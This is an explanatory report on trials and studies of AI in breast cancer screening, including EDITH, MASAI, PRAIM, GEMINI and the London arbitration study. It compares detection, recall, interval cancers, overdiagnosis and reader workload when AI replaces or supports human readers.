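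The researchers randomly assign one AI system to each centre and one of three groups to each clinic day, so all the women screened at a centre on the same day follow the same pathway. Women take part unless they opt out, in which case two people read their images without AI. Two people also read any mammogram that the AI cannot, for example because the woman has breast implants, but the researchers still count her in her assigned group so that the results will reflect how each pathway would work in practice.

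| | Standard group | Second-reader group | Triage group |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI assesses the images | Never | After one person has read them | Before anyone reads them |
| Human readers before arbitration | Two | One | One for a low score, two for a high score |
| Do readers know the AI's result? | There is none | No, the human reads first | Yes |
| What goes to arbitration | Disagreements | Disagreements | Disagreements and all very high scores |

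Press accounts have confused the two AI groups. In one group, AI grades each woman's likelihood of cancer before one or two experts check the images, but dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer*, for example, says that NHS experts do the grading. In the other group, the registration shows that AI replaces the second reader. University of Warwick's *EDITH* can mislead on this point because it says the AI comes after the NHS expert to look for cancers that the expert might have missed, which sounds like an extra check on top of double reading. Women may have two human readers plus AI only during a short set-up period at each centre.

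### Which check disappears, and for whom

In the second-reader group, AI replaces the routine second human reading for every woman. If the reader and the AI disagree, another person looks at the images in arbitration. If they both clear her, only one person has seen her images. In the triage group, only women with high scores get a second human reading. Sending all images with very high scores to arbitration also guards against readers dismissing a correct warning, because another person must look even if both readers see nothing.

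If the AI gives 800 of 1,000 women a low score, the triage group needs 1,200 human readings before arbitration, compared with 1,000 in the second-reader group and 2,000 under standard double reading.

Public descriptions of the trial have not always made this loss clear. University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026), dated May, said that at least two human experts would make final decisions about cancer detection. The registration says the same, and Warwick's trial page refers to final decisions by "standard human arbitration". These statements make sense for disputed cases, but when one reader and the AI both clear a woman, there is no dispute to arbitrate. The version online when recruitment began, University of Warwick's *Information for the public*, is more accurate. It omits the assurance about two experts and says only that at least one will look at every image.

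Taylor-Phillips has stressed that all clinical decisions in EDITH will remain with NHS staff. Staff do decide whether to recall a woman, but in the triage group the AI's score determines how many people read her mammogram, and no clinician approves each allocation. By the definitions used here, the AI is therefore autonomous when it allocates readers, although it is assistive in the recall decision.

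The two designs also differ in what the remaining reader knows about the AI's assessment. In the second-reader group, the reader searches the images before the AI has assessed them, so its result cannot be falsely reassuring. In the triage group, a lone reader knows that the AI rated cancer as unlikely. This kind of reassurance seems to have made the Nottingham readers miss more cancers. Women with low scores should have few cancers, but a second reader would be most useful for the cancers they do have.

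### What the trial can show about the remaining check

EDITH's two primary outcomes are the share of screened women in whom the service detects cancer and the share it recalls. The researchers will compare each AI group with the standard group. They will treat one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful improvement and accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. They chose the cancer figure to match the difference seen in MASAI, the Swedish trial. Across 2.1 million screens a year, those margins would mean 2,100 more cancers found and 4,200 more women recalled.

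These outcomes can show whether a whole pathway finds more cancer than double reading does, but not how much of the result comes from the AI and how much from the person checking it. Suppose 220,000 women are in the triage group, 1,760 of them have cancer and the AI gives 176 of those a low score. At the Nottingham rates, readers would find 125 of the 176 (71%) without the AI's output and 69 (39%) with it. The difference is 56 cancers, or about 0.26 per 1,000 women screened. If the AI helped readers find 1.3 more cancers per 1,000 elsewhere, the trial would still show an overall gain of about one per 1,000. The Nottingham rates may be far too pessimistic for real screening, but the example shows how a pathway can find more cancer overall while the people checking the AI miss more of its errors.

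EDITH cannot isolate the effect of showing readers the AI's score because it has no group in which one person reads low-scoring mammograms without seeing the score. Its researchers will study readers' behaviour and performance, including the effects of experience, time on task and the number of images read in a batch. They also plan to run the competing AI systems on stored mammograms from the trial. If they include the standard group, they could identify women the AI would have scored low and see how many cancers two human readers found among them. Comparing these women with low-scoring women in the triage group would show the combined effect of removing one reader and showing the other the AI's score.

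A slow loss of skill would be harder to detect. Because every centre runs all three pathways, the same readers will probably work on all of them. If working with AI made them worse at reading without it, their performance in the standard group would fall, which could make the AI pathways look better than they are.

The most informative evidence on missed cancers will come later, from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Some of these cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram, and others grew afterwards. A fall in their number is better evidence of benefit than a rise in detection, because the extra cancers detected may include harmless ones. The researchers will follow women for four years after their screening episode closes, but they plan to publish their main analysis before they have the interval cancer data. If recruitment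 lasts three years, as NHS England expects, the last women to join will not complete three years of follow-up until late 2032, and ministers may have to decide before then whether to remove the second reader.

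## What happens when human readers arbitrate the AI's findings?

When AI replaces the second reader, people deal with its mistakes in arbitration. If the AI flags a woman whom the first reader cleared, the arbitrators can stop a needless recall or confirm a cancer that the reader missed. They can also dismiss a cancer that the AI correctly flagged. Two NHS studies published in *Nature Cancer* in March 2026 give an early idea of what EDITH may find.

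### Old mammograms, new arbitrators

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, ran Google's AI system on the old mammograms of 50,000 women from two London screening centres. The system could not read about 9% of the mammograms, for example because the woman had implants or more than the standard four images. Excluding these and a few incomplete records left 45,602 women.

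The researchers ran each woman's case through two versions of the pathway. The human arm used the decisions that her two readers had recorded at the time. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. One centre arbitrated only disagreements and the other arbitrated every proposed recall, and the researchers applied each centre's own rule. Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, carried out the resulting 8,732 arbitrations across the two arms. Their decisions did not affect the women's care.

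Earlier studies had mostly simulated arbitration, so they could not show how people respond to an AI system's findings. In this study, the pair of arbitrating readers looked at the current mammograms and any from the previous screening round. They then saw the first reader's notes and the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas. The 22 readers had prepared with a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases with answers, and only one had used AI before.

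### Why sensitivity is near 50%

After arbitration, sensitivity was 48.0% in the human arm and 49.2% in the AI arm. Warren and colleagues measured this against all 723 cancers diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram. The original screening found 352 of these, another 136 were interval cancers, and the next screening round found 235. A pathway that caught all 352 and none of the others would have a sensitivity of 49%. Some of the others had probably not yet appeared at the time of the mammogram, so these figures don't mean that NHS screening misses half of the cancers it could find.

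The long follow-up makes it possible to examine whether AI could have found the later cancers sooner. The "before" columns below count a woman as flagged if either member of the pair (two readers, or one reader and the AI) marked her for recall.

| | Human arm, before arbitration | Human arm, after | AI arm, before arbitration | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
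| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next round (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The 100% is true by definition, because a cancer counted as found at the original screen only if at least one reader had flagged it.

Before arbitration, the AI arm flagged 44 interval cancers and the human arm flagged 21. Arbitration reduced these to 12 and 8. Overall, the AI arm detected nine more of the 723 cancers than the human arm, a difference that chance could explain. Warren and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to five percentage points, or 36 cancers. The 95% confidence interval, from 0.7 points worse to 3.2 points better, was well within that limit. So AI could take over the second reading in this experiment without any sign of harm, but most of the earlier detection it seemed to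 offer was lost when people reviewed its findings.

Arbitration also prevented many unnecessary recalls. The first reader or the AI had flagged about 5,300 of the 44,879 women without cancer. The arbitrators reduced this to about 1,400 recalls, slightly fewer than in the human arm.

### Fewer readings, more arbitrations

Replacing the second reader with AI halves the number of readings people do before arbitration. But the AI and the first reader disagreed more often than two human readers did, so some of the work moved to arbitration.

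| | Centre that arbitrates disagreements | Centre that arbitrates every proposed recall |
|---|---|---|
| First and second readings, human arm | 46,038 | 45,166 |
| Human readings before arbitration, AI arm | 23,019 | 22,583 |
| Arbitrations, human arm | 891 | 2,558 |
| Arbitrations, AI arm | 2,158 | 3,125 |
| Change in arbitrations | +142% | +22% |
| Reported saving in reading time | 36% | 44% |
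| Saving with arbitration counted in both arms | 33% | 34% |

The rise was smaller at the second centre because its arbitrators already reviewed every woman anyone had flagged. At the first centre, the two human readers had disagreed about 3.9% of women, while the AI and the first reader disagreed about 9.4%.

The last two rows of the table differ because they use different ways of counting the original arbitrations. Warren and colleagues assume that an arbitration takes five times as much reader time as a single reading. On that assumption, the human arm's work at both centres is equivalent to 108,449 readings (91,204 readings plus 3,449 arbitrations at five each). The AI arm's is equivalent to 72,017, which is 34% less. The paper reports 40%. Subtracting the extra arbitrations from the readings saved and dividing by the 91,204 readings alone gives that figure, so the researchers appear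 to have left the original arbitrations out of the total. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), Google's own account of the work, repeats the range of 36% to 44%.

The saving shrinks a little more in a whole service, because two people would still have to read the mammograms that the AI can't. Adding two readings for each of those 4,354 women to both arms reduces the saving to 31%. That is still large, and it doesn't depend much on the guess about arbitration time, because an arbitration would have to take about 25 times as long as a reading to cancel it.

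The bigger concern for a manager is who does the remaining work. With the same weighting, arbitration takes up 9% of reading time in the first centre's human arm and 32% in its AI arm. If that centre screened these 23,019 women in a year, using AI would increase its arbitrators' workload from about 17 cases a week to 41. Warren and colleagues note that different professional groups may do the initial reading and the arbitration. A centre that lets only its most experienced readers arbitrate could therefore save time overall and still have too few of those readers. Raising the AI's operating threshold would reduce disagreements but would usually mean more missed cancers.

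### The 93 cancers that readers dismissed

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or developed it within 39 months. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next round. Specialists outside the experiment had marked where most of the cancers were, or where they later appeared, so Warren and colleagues could check whether the AI's boxes were in the right place.

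| Where the AI had drawn its boxes | Women |
|---|---|
| On the cancer and nowhere else | 24 |
| On the cancer and also on other areas | 20 |
| On one of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Not on the cancer | 36 |
| Location of the cancer unknown | 9 |

The AI correctly flagged the 36 women in the fourth row as having cancer but marked the wrong place. The readers correctly judged that nothing in the marked area justified a recall. If they had recalled these women anyway, the clinics would have concentrated on the marked area. They might have found the cancer elsewhere in the breast, or missed it and sent the women home reassured. These cases provide little evidence about whether readers resist good advice, because the AI's advice was only partly right.

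The decisions about the 24 women in the first row are harder to excuse. The AI had marked only the cancer, and two trained readers still decided against a recall. But the readers did not know which flags were correct. They also overruled the AI on 2,307 women who stayed free of cancer, so they were right about 96% of the time when they dismissed its advice. If they had accepted every flag, they would have recalled up to 93 more women with cancer and 2,307 more without, and the recall rate in the AI arm would have risen from 3.9% to about 9%.

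Earlier mammograms seem to have contributed to these dismissals. Readers had them for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all arbitrations in the AI arm. An area that has not changed in three years is usually harmless, but the AI could not make this comparison because it analysed only the current images. The comparison may mislead readers when a cancer grows slowly. The evidence for this is thin, though, because readers said the earlier images had changed their decision in 66% of the dismissed cancers that had them, not much more than the 60% for all arbitrations with earlier images in the AI arm.

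Readers may also want stronger evidence before they act on a flag from a machine. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD added AI to ordinary double reading, and a panel discussed every woman whom either reader or the AI had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results for women with a single flag. When the flag came from a radiologist, the panel recalled 14.2% of the women, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. When it came from the AI, the panel recalled 4.6%, and 22% of those recalled had cancer. So 1,000 flags from the AI alone led to about ten cancer diagnoses, compared with about five for 1,000 flags from one radiologist alone.

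The pattern was similar when two readers agreed. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, panels recalled 57.2% of the women flagged by both radiologists and 38.6% of those flagged by one radiologist and the AI. Cancer was found in 2.5% of the women recalled from the first group and 25% of those recalled from the second.

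This looks like a double standard, but it could also be good judgement. If the AI's flags are a mix of obvious false alarms and fairly clear cancers, a panel that sorts them well will recall few women and find cancer in many of those it recalls. Telling which explanation is right requires knowing how many of the women whose flags were dismissed later developed cancer, which the Swedish researchers had not yet analysed. The London data show that some dismissed flags were correct, but not that the readers would have accepted the same boxes if a colleague had drawn them. An experiment could test this by changing only the label on the boxes, as in the study of physicians that Sánchez describes.

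### GEMINI in Aberdeen

In London, the arbitrators' decisions affected nobody's care. GEMINI used an AI system called Mia in a working service, though in a more cautious role. It ran in Aberdeen from February to October 2023 and is described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026). Double reading and arbitration went ahead as usual, and nobody involved saw the AI's output. If this process ended in a decision not to recall a woman the AI had flagged, two or three senior readers looked again with the AI's marks in view.

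Of the 10,889 women in the evaluation, 1,345 had this extra review. The senior readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine screening. That is one more cancer for every 122 reviews. Seven of the 11 were invasive. A reader had already dismissed four of the 11 during routine arbitration. The AI's marks may have helped the senior readers recognise these cancers, but the extra look itself could explain some of the gain, since the study had no group who looked again without the marks.

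A German study found a similar number of extra cancers but recalled many more women. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added AI to double reading for 15,356 women. This sent 861 more cases to the panel, which led to 149 more recalls and ten more cancers detected. The German panel recalled about 15 women for each extra cancer, and the Aberdeen panel recalled five. The AI systems and populations differed, so the gap may not reflect the panels' judgement. But it shows that the number of extra cancers is a poor guide to how strict a panel was.

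### Does a quick review mean a careless one?

A member of the Aberdeen team timed the extra reviews with a stopwatch.

| Length of review | Reviews | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 (63.0%) | 7 (0.8%) | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 (26.5%) | 19 (5.3%) | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 (8.5%) | 19 (16.7%) | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 (1.2%) | 5 (31.3%) | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 (0.7%) | 5 (50.0%) | 0 |

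Readers chose how long to look at each finding, presumably according to what they saw. They can dismiss a calcified blood vessel in a few seconds, but with a faint distortion they zoom in, bring up the old images and talk it over, and they are also more likely to recall the patient. The table would look much the same if every quick dismissal had been correct, so it doesn't show that taking longer helped readers find more, or that a two-minute minimum would have saved lives.

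For the same reason, it can't show that the quick dismissals were safe. De Vries and colleagues take the short times as a sign that senior readers could assess the AI's opinion critically and override it quickly. They may be right, but they did not yet have the three years of follow-up needed to learn which of the 1,290 women whose flags were dismissed had cancer. If dismissed flags preceded a cancer diagnosis as often in Aberdeen as in London, about 50 of those women would have a diagnosis within 39 months. Even with that follow-up, researchers would have to assign review times at random to learn whether longer reviews would have helped.

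The recorded reasons for dismissal show that the senior readers could usually see what the AI had marked but interpreted it differently. In 53.6% of dismissals, they had compared the images with earlier ones and seen no notable change. In another 30.2%, the marked area had benign features, and in 7.0% it was calcium in a blood vessel. They reported seeing no lesion in only 2.4%.

### What ran live and what the researchers simulated

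The extra review was the only part of GEMINI that affected patients. The researchers simulated the rest using stored AI results, and assessed a total of 17 ways of using the system. Their main one combines the live extra review with a simulation in which the AI replaces the second reader whenever it and the first reader both clear a woman. They estimate that this combination would find 10.4% more cancers than double reading, leave the recall rate almost unchanged and reduce the number of human readings by up to 31%.

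The 10.4% increase in detection comes from 11 cancers that were actually found, whereas the 31% saving is an estimate, because the second readers did the work it assumes they would skip. The first readers knew that a colleague would also read each mammogram, and they might have been more careful, or more tired, without one. The estimate also assumes that one person does each extra review. The saving falls to 25% with two people and 19% with three. The Aberdeen panel had two or three members, so these lower figures describe the service that found the cancers. The University of Aberdeen's press release, *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*, gives the potential saving as more than 30%.

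In the live part, an old coding error ended a mammographer's session after 30 minutes without activity, so the images of 4,992 women never reached the AI. Two people still read each of these women's mammograms, so the women received normal care, and the readers' detection and recall rates were about the same for them as for the other women. At the rate seen in the evaluation, though, using the AI would have led to the detection of about five more cancers among them. In a service that no longer had second readers, a similar error would leave nearly 5,000 mammograms without the staff to read them a second time.

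Mia's developer had also recommended recalibrating the system before the start by adjusting its operating thresholds to the clinic's current images. Time and governance constraints prevented this, so De Vries and colleagues used thresholds from older data at the same site. The AI then flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier data. The rise may have been caused by a software change on the mammography machines or by natural variation. In a group of this size, an increase of 1.6 percentage points means about 170 more flagged women, and senior readers have to deal with most of the extra false alarms.

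### What would help a reviewer confirm a faint cancer

Most basically, arbitrators need the AI to mark the right place. Before arbitration, the London AI system flagged 27% of the women with interval cancers but marked the cancer in only 16%. For cancers found at the next round, the figures were 29% and 15%. The system also drew an average of 1.27 wrong boxes per dismissed cancer, compared with 0.52 per cancer overall. A reader who sees a box around harmless tissue has some reason to doubt the next one.

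The system calculated a score for every box but did not display it, so a box that had barely passed the threshold looked the same as one far above it. It also did not show whether it had detected a mass or a cluster of calcium specks (calcifications). Of the 21 readers who answered a survey, 12 thought it flagged calcifications too readily. If they had known which boxes marked calcifications, they could have been sceptical about those and taken the others more seriously. Twelve also thought the system was unreliable when earlier mammograms existed. A system that compared the old and new images could drop many false alarms by itself and point out a small change that a person had overlooked.

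Warren and colleagues suggest most of these improvements, along with feedback on which flags turned out to be cancers, but they did not test any of them. Feedback will be slow, because a reader who wrongly dismisses a flag may not find out for three years.

Some early cancers will remain impossible to confirm from a mammogram, however good the AI's explanation is. By Warren and colleagues' counts, about one in 26 women whose AI flag the readers dismissed was diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, compared with about one in 150 of the other women not recalled in the AI arm. A service could offer the first group another type of scan or invite them back after a year, rather than recalling them immediately or leaving them to wait three years. This would involve about 53 of every 1,000 women screened, and most of them would go through extra worry and tests without benefit.

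## Does screening with fewer human readings miss more cancers?

A second human reading finds a few extra cancers but doubles the work. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis that put the gain at 0.44 cancers per 1,000 people screened. At that rate, the NHS would find about 920 fewer cancers a year among its 2.1 million screens if it dropped the second reading without replacing it. An AI system that takes over some of the readings has to make up this loss. It seems to have done so in the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening, though the results don't rule out a modest rise in missed cancers.

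### How MASAI divided the work

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared AI-supported screening with standard double reading in about 106,000 women. Software randomly assigned each woman to a group at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10 (about 7% of the total), and one read each of the others. The program also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more, and the researchers asked radiologists to keep these marks off until the end of their own reading.

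However, the radiologists could see the score from the start. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that they did this deliberately to create a useful bias. Knowing that cancer is rare among low scores should help a reader raise fewer false alarms, and knowing that it is common among high scores should help her overlook less. But a low score could also lead a lone reader to cut her search short, as false reassurance seems to have done in the Nottingham experiment. The Swedish radiologists did not simply follow the scores. Their instructions were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive, and they recalled only 38.9% of them.

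In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, which covered the cancers that appeared after screening.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
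| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 44% fall in readings already accounts for consensus meetings, where two radiologists settle a difficult case. These meetings hardly increased in Sweden, but arbitrations rose at both centres in the London study, probably because the AI's flag counted as a reader's vote and sent a case to arbitration by itself. In Sweden, a radiologist first had to agree that the case needed discussion.

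### The women who lost a reader

Lång and colleagues report how many cancers were found at each score among the first 39,996 women in the AI group. Of the 244 cancers, 208 were among the 2,875 women with a score of 10, whose examinations still had two readers. Single readers found the other 36 among 36,815 women. Only six of those 36 were in women with scores of 1 to 7, a rate of one per 5,000 examinations.

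These figures include only detected cancers. If a lone reader missed a cancer in a woman with a low score, it would not be counted until she developed symptoms or returned for her next screen. In earlier studies of the same version of Transpara, 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10 at the previous screen, so the other 55% were in women who would now have a single reader. A second reader could not have found most of these, because only about 20–30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs when specialists re-examine the earlier mammogram. Still, single reading in MASAI risked missing some cancers that a second reader might have found, which is why the researchers made the interval cancer rate their main outcome.

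### What "non-inferior" means

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than an agreed amount. The MASAI researchers decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, weighing missed cancers against the saving in work. The rates they observed correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval (0.65 to 1.18) was below 1.20, so they could call AI-supported screening non-inferior.

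The result makes a rise of more than 18% in interval cancers unlikely, but it does not show that AI reduces them or that the two methods are equally good. The control group had 93 interval cancers, and the confidence interval is compatible with about 60 to 110 in the AI group. The difference of 11 cancers, which Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) describes as a 12% reduction, could easily be due to chance.

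The same caution applies to the type of cancer. The Independent's *AI could transform breast cancer screening after landmark trial* reports 16% fewer invasive cancers, 21% fewer large ones and 27% fewer of aggressive subtypes. These percentages refer to interval cancers and come from small counts (75 against 89, 38 against 48, and 43 against 59), which Gommers and colleagues present only descriptively. All three differences favour AI, which is mildly encouraging.

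As in EDITH, a gain among women with high scores could hide a loss among those with low scores. Nobody ran the AI on the control group's mammograms during the trial, so the results cannot rule this out. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's images to test newer software on. They could also use these images to compare low-scoring women in both groups.

### Why finding more cancers may not help

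Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). But sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers, so every extra detection raises it, even an overdiagnosis.

Overdiagnosis happens when screening finds a breast cancer that would never have caused symptoms, either because it grows very slowly or because the woman has few years left to live. Doctors cannot tell which cancers these are, so they treat nearly all the cancers they find, and a woman may have surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry for no benefit. She will probably believe that screening saved her life. Because nobody can see what her cancer would have done without treatment, researchers can estimate overdiagnosis only by comparing large groups of women over many years.

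In MASAI, the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and about 11 fewer interval cancers than the double-reading group, or about 65 more in total (420 against 355). Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers. Chance may explain part of the excess. The rest must be cancers that double reading would have found at a later screen, in which case finding them earlier may be a real benefit, or cancers that would otherwise never have been diagnosed. If most were found early, the AI group should have fewer cancers in later screening rounds.

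The trial is stronger evidence of earlier detection than of benefit. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread beyond the duct or lobule where they began. In situ cancers, especially low-grade ones, are the usual source of concern about overdiagnosis, but both groups had the same number of low-grade ductal cancers (three). Radiologists with AI also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the control group. Hernström and colleagues conclude that the extra cancers were mostly relevant to women's health. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade, and the number of tumours larger than 20 mm barely differed (44 against 48).

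### PRAIM: faster readings, not fewer

In Germany's PRAIM study, two radiologists still read every mammogram, so the question is whether they read worse when the AI has already labelled an image normal. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists chose for each case whether to use a viewer with AI from the company Vara, which employed some of the researchers. A woman was counted in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists submitted a report through that viewer.

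The AI labelled the least suspicious examinations, 59.4% of those in the AI group, as "normal", and radiologists saw this label in their case list before they opened the images. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed nothing until the radiologist had decided. If the radiologist had judged the examination normal, the AI then displayed a warning with the suspicious area marked, which the radiologist had to accept or reject.

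| What happened in the AI group | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Score high enough for a warning | 3,959 |
| Radiologist cleared the images, so the warning appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the warning | 1,077 |
| Recall followed | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the warnings they saw, and one warning in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. In Aberdeen, senior readers had to review 122 flagged cases for each extra cancer, partly because the AI there flagged a share of women nearly ten times as large. Reviewers can give each warning more attention when the AI issues fewer.

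Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This is probably too strong, since a second radiologist also read the images and might have flagged some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were correct. The researchers plan to look for later cancers in these women after two to three years.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal, 30 seconds on those without a label and 99 seconds on those that scored high enough for a warning. Easier images would take less time anyway, as with the Aberdeen review times. The researchers could not time readings in the control group, so they cannot say how much of the difference the label caused.

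There is weak evidence that the "normal" label led radiologists to miss cancers. The AI also rated the control group's images, but radiologists using the ordinary viewer couldn't see the results. Among the examinations the AI rated normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group, or 16 more. That loss is small compared with the 204 cancers found after a warning. It may not be real, because a radiologist who noticed something odd in a "normal" image could switch to the ordinary viewer before submitting her report, which could move the case into the control group.

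The study's main weakness was that radiologists could switch between the AI viewer and their usual software. The AI viewer lacked a linked zoom for much of the study, and marks made in it did not transfer well to consensus meetings with colleagues who used other software. Some radiologists read the "normal" cases in the AI viewer and then returned to their usual software for the rest, so the control group contained more of the suspicious cases.

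Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to the kinds of cases that radiologists were about equally likely to read with or without AI. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After it, they were 6.7 and 5.7, so the rate was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The correction also changed the recall rate with AI from higher than the rate without it (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000) to slightly lower (37.4 against 38.3). The correction seems reasonable, and the result held up in several checks, but a conclusion that depends this much on a statistical model is weaker than one from a randomised trial. Overdiagnosis is also a bigger concern here than in MASAI, because about 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers detected per 1,000 women were in situ.

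### Stockholm and Copenhagen

ScreenTrustCAD, at a Stockholm hospital, tested AI as a replacement for one of the two readers. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an AI system each assess 55,581 women's mammograms without seeing the others' answers. Since a panel discussed every woman whom any of the three had flagged, the researchers could work out how many cancers each combination of first readers would have led to:

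- Two radiologists would have found 250.
- One radiologist and the AI would have found 261.
- All three together found 269.

Replacing the second radiologist with the AI would have caught 19 more cancers but missed eight that only the second radiologist flagged, for a net gain of 11. The women with those eight cancers would be worse off and would have no way of knowing it. The study could not count the cancers that both radiologists and the AI missed, because the researchers did not follow up women whom all three had cleared.

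The hospital has since replaced one of the two human readings with AI. Healthcare in Europe's *One AI, one radiologist* reports fewer false positives, more cancers found and an end to evening and weekend reading. Imaging Technology News (2024) reports similar one-year findings from Lunit, which makes the software and helped fund the trial. Neither set can show whether interval cancers have become more common.

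Denmark's Capital Region has used AI in routine screening since November 2021. If the AI gives a woman's mammogram a low score, it counts as the first reader and one radiologist is the second. Two radiologists read the rest of the mammograms, with AI support. Vejborg, who heads the programme, reports in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* (2026) that this reduced reading work by 33.5% in the first 11 months. The share of screened women with a detected cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%. However, these figures come from two different periods, and most women in the second had waited longer since their last mammogram, which gives cancers more time to grow.

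Her figures also show that the remaining reader catches some cancers to which the AI gives low scores. Up to the end of 2022, radiologists recalled 215 of the 53,438 women with low scores, and 14 of those recalled had cancer. In all 14, the lesion was new or had changed since the last mammogram. This AI, like the one in London, could not compare a mammogram with an earlier one.

### Results for the AI alone

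In all four programmes, a radiologist looked at every woman's images. Most results therefore describe people working with AI, and the results for AI alone come from calculations.

| | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | All the results above | Not tested |
| PRAIM | Detection 17.6% higher than without AI | Detection 16.7% higher if nobody had read the "normal" examinations |
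| ScreenTrustCAD | 261 cancers, against 250 for two radiologists | 246 cancers with AI as the only first reader and two radiologists still deciding on recalls |
| Danish programme | Detection up from 0.70% to 0.82% | 2.8 times as many false positives as radiologists, at the same sensitivity, on old mammograms |

The scenario calculated in PRAIM is the most attractive for a service short of staff, since it would remove 56.7% of the readings, but it would miss the 20 cancers that radiologists found among "normal" examinations. Radiologists would still read the difficult cases, and the calculation assumes that they would read those just as well if they never saw an easy one. It also leaves out any cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

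### Why missed cancers surface slowly

Further tests usually reveal a false alarm within weeks, but a missed cancer may take years to come to light. The woman has no reason to question her normal result until she finds a lump or attends her next screen. Her diagnosis then has to reach a cancer registry, and somebody has to match it to the earlier mammogram. MASAI enrolled its first woman in April 2021, and its interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. In Denmark, Vejborg still listed interval cancer data as the next step in February 2026, more than four years after the programme began to use AI.

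Even when the data arrive, a single service may not be able to detect a problem. If interval cancers occurred at the rate in MASAI's control group, a service that screens 50,000 women a year would expect about 88 from each year's screening. An AI system that raised the rate by 20% would increase that to about 106. But chance alone often moves such a count by ten in either direction, so managers might need several years of results to be confident that anything was wrong.

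By then the software will probably have changed. The Danish programme has moved from Transpara 1.7.0, the version tested in MASAI, to 2.1.0. Vara's product was updated ten times during PRAIM, and three of those updates changed the AI models. The best evidence on missed cancers will therefore usually come from a version that services no longer use. Newer versions are likely to be better on average, but nobody will have measured their interval cancers.

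### Would the Swedish result hold in the NHS?

The biggest difference between screening in Sweden and in the NHS is the time between screens. Swedish women are screened every 18 months if they are under 55 and every two years after that, while women in the NHS wait three years, so a missed cancer has longer to grow before the next screen. The London study found about three interval cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 in MASAI's control group. A 20% rise would mean about 0.35 more per 1,000 in Sweden and 0.6 more in London. Across the NHS, the London figure would mean about 1,250 more women a year, so a margin that seems acceptable in Sweden may not be acceptable in the UK. But finding a cancer early also helps more when the next screen is three years away, so the longer interval could increase the benefit of AI too. More than a third of the women in MASAI were also under 50, too young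 for an NHS invitation.

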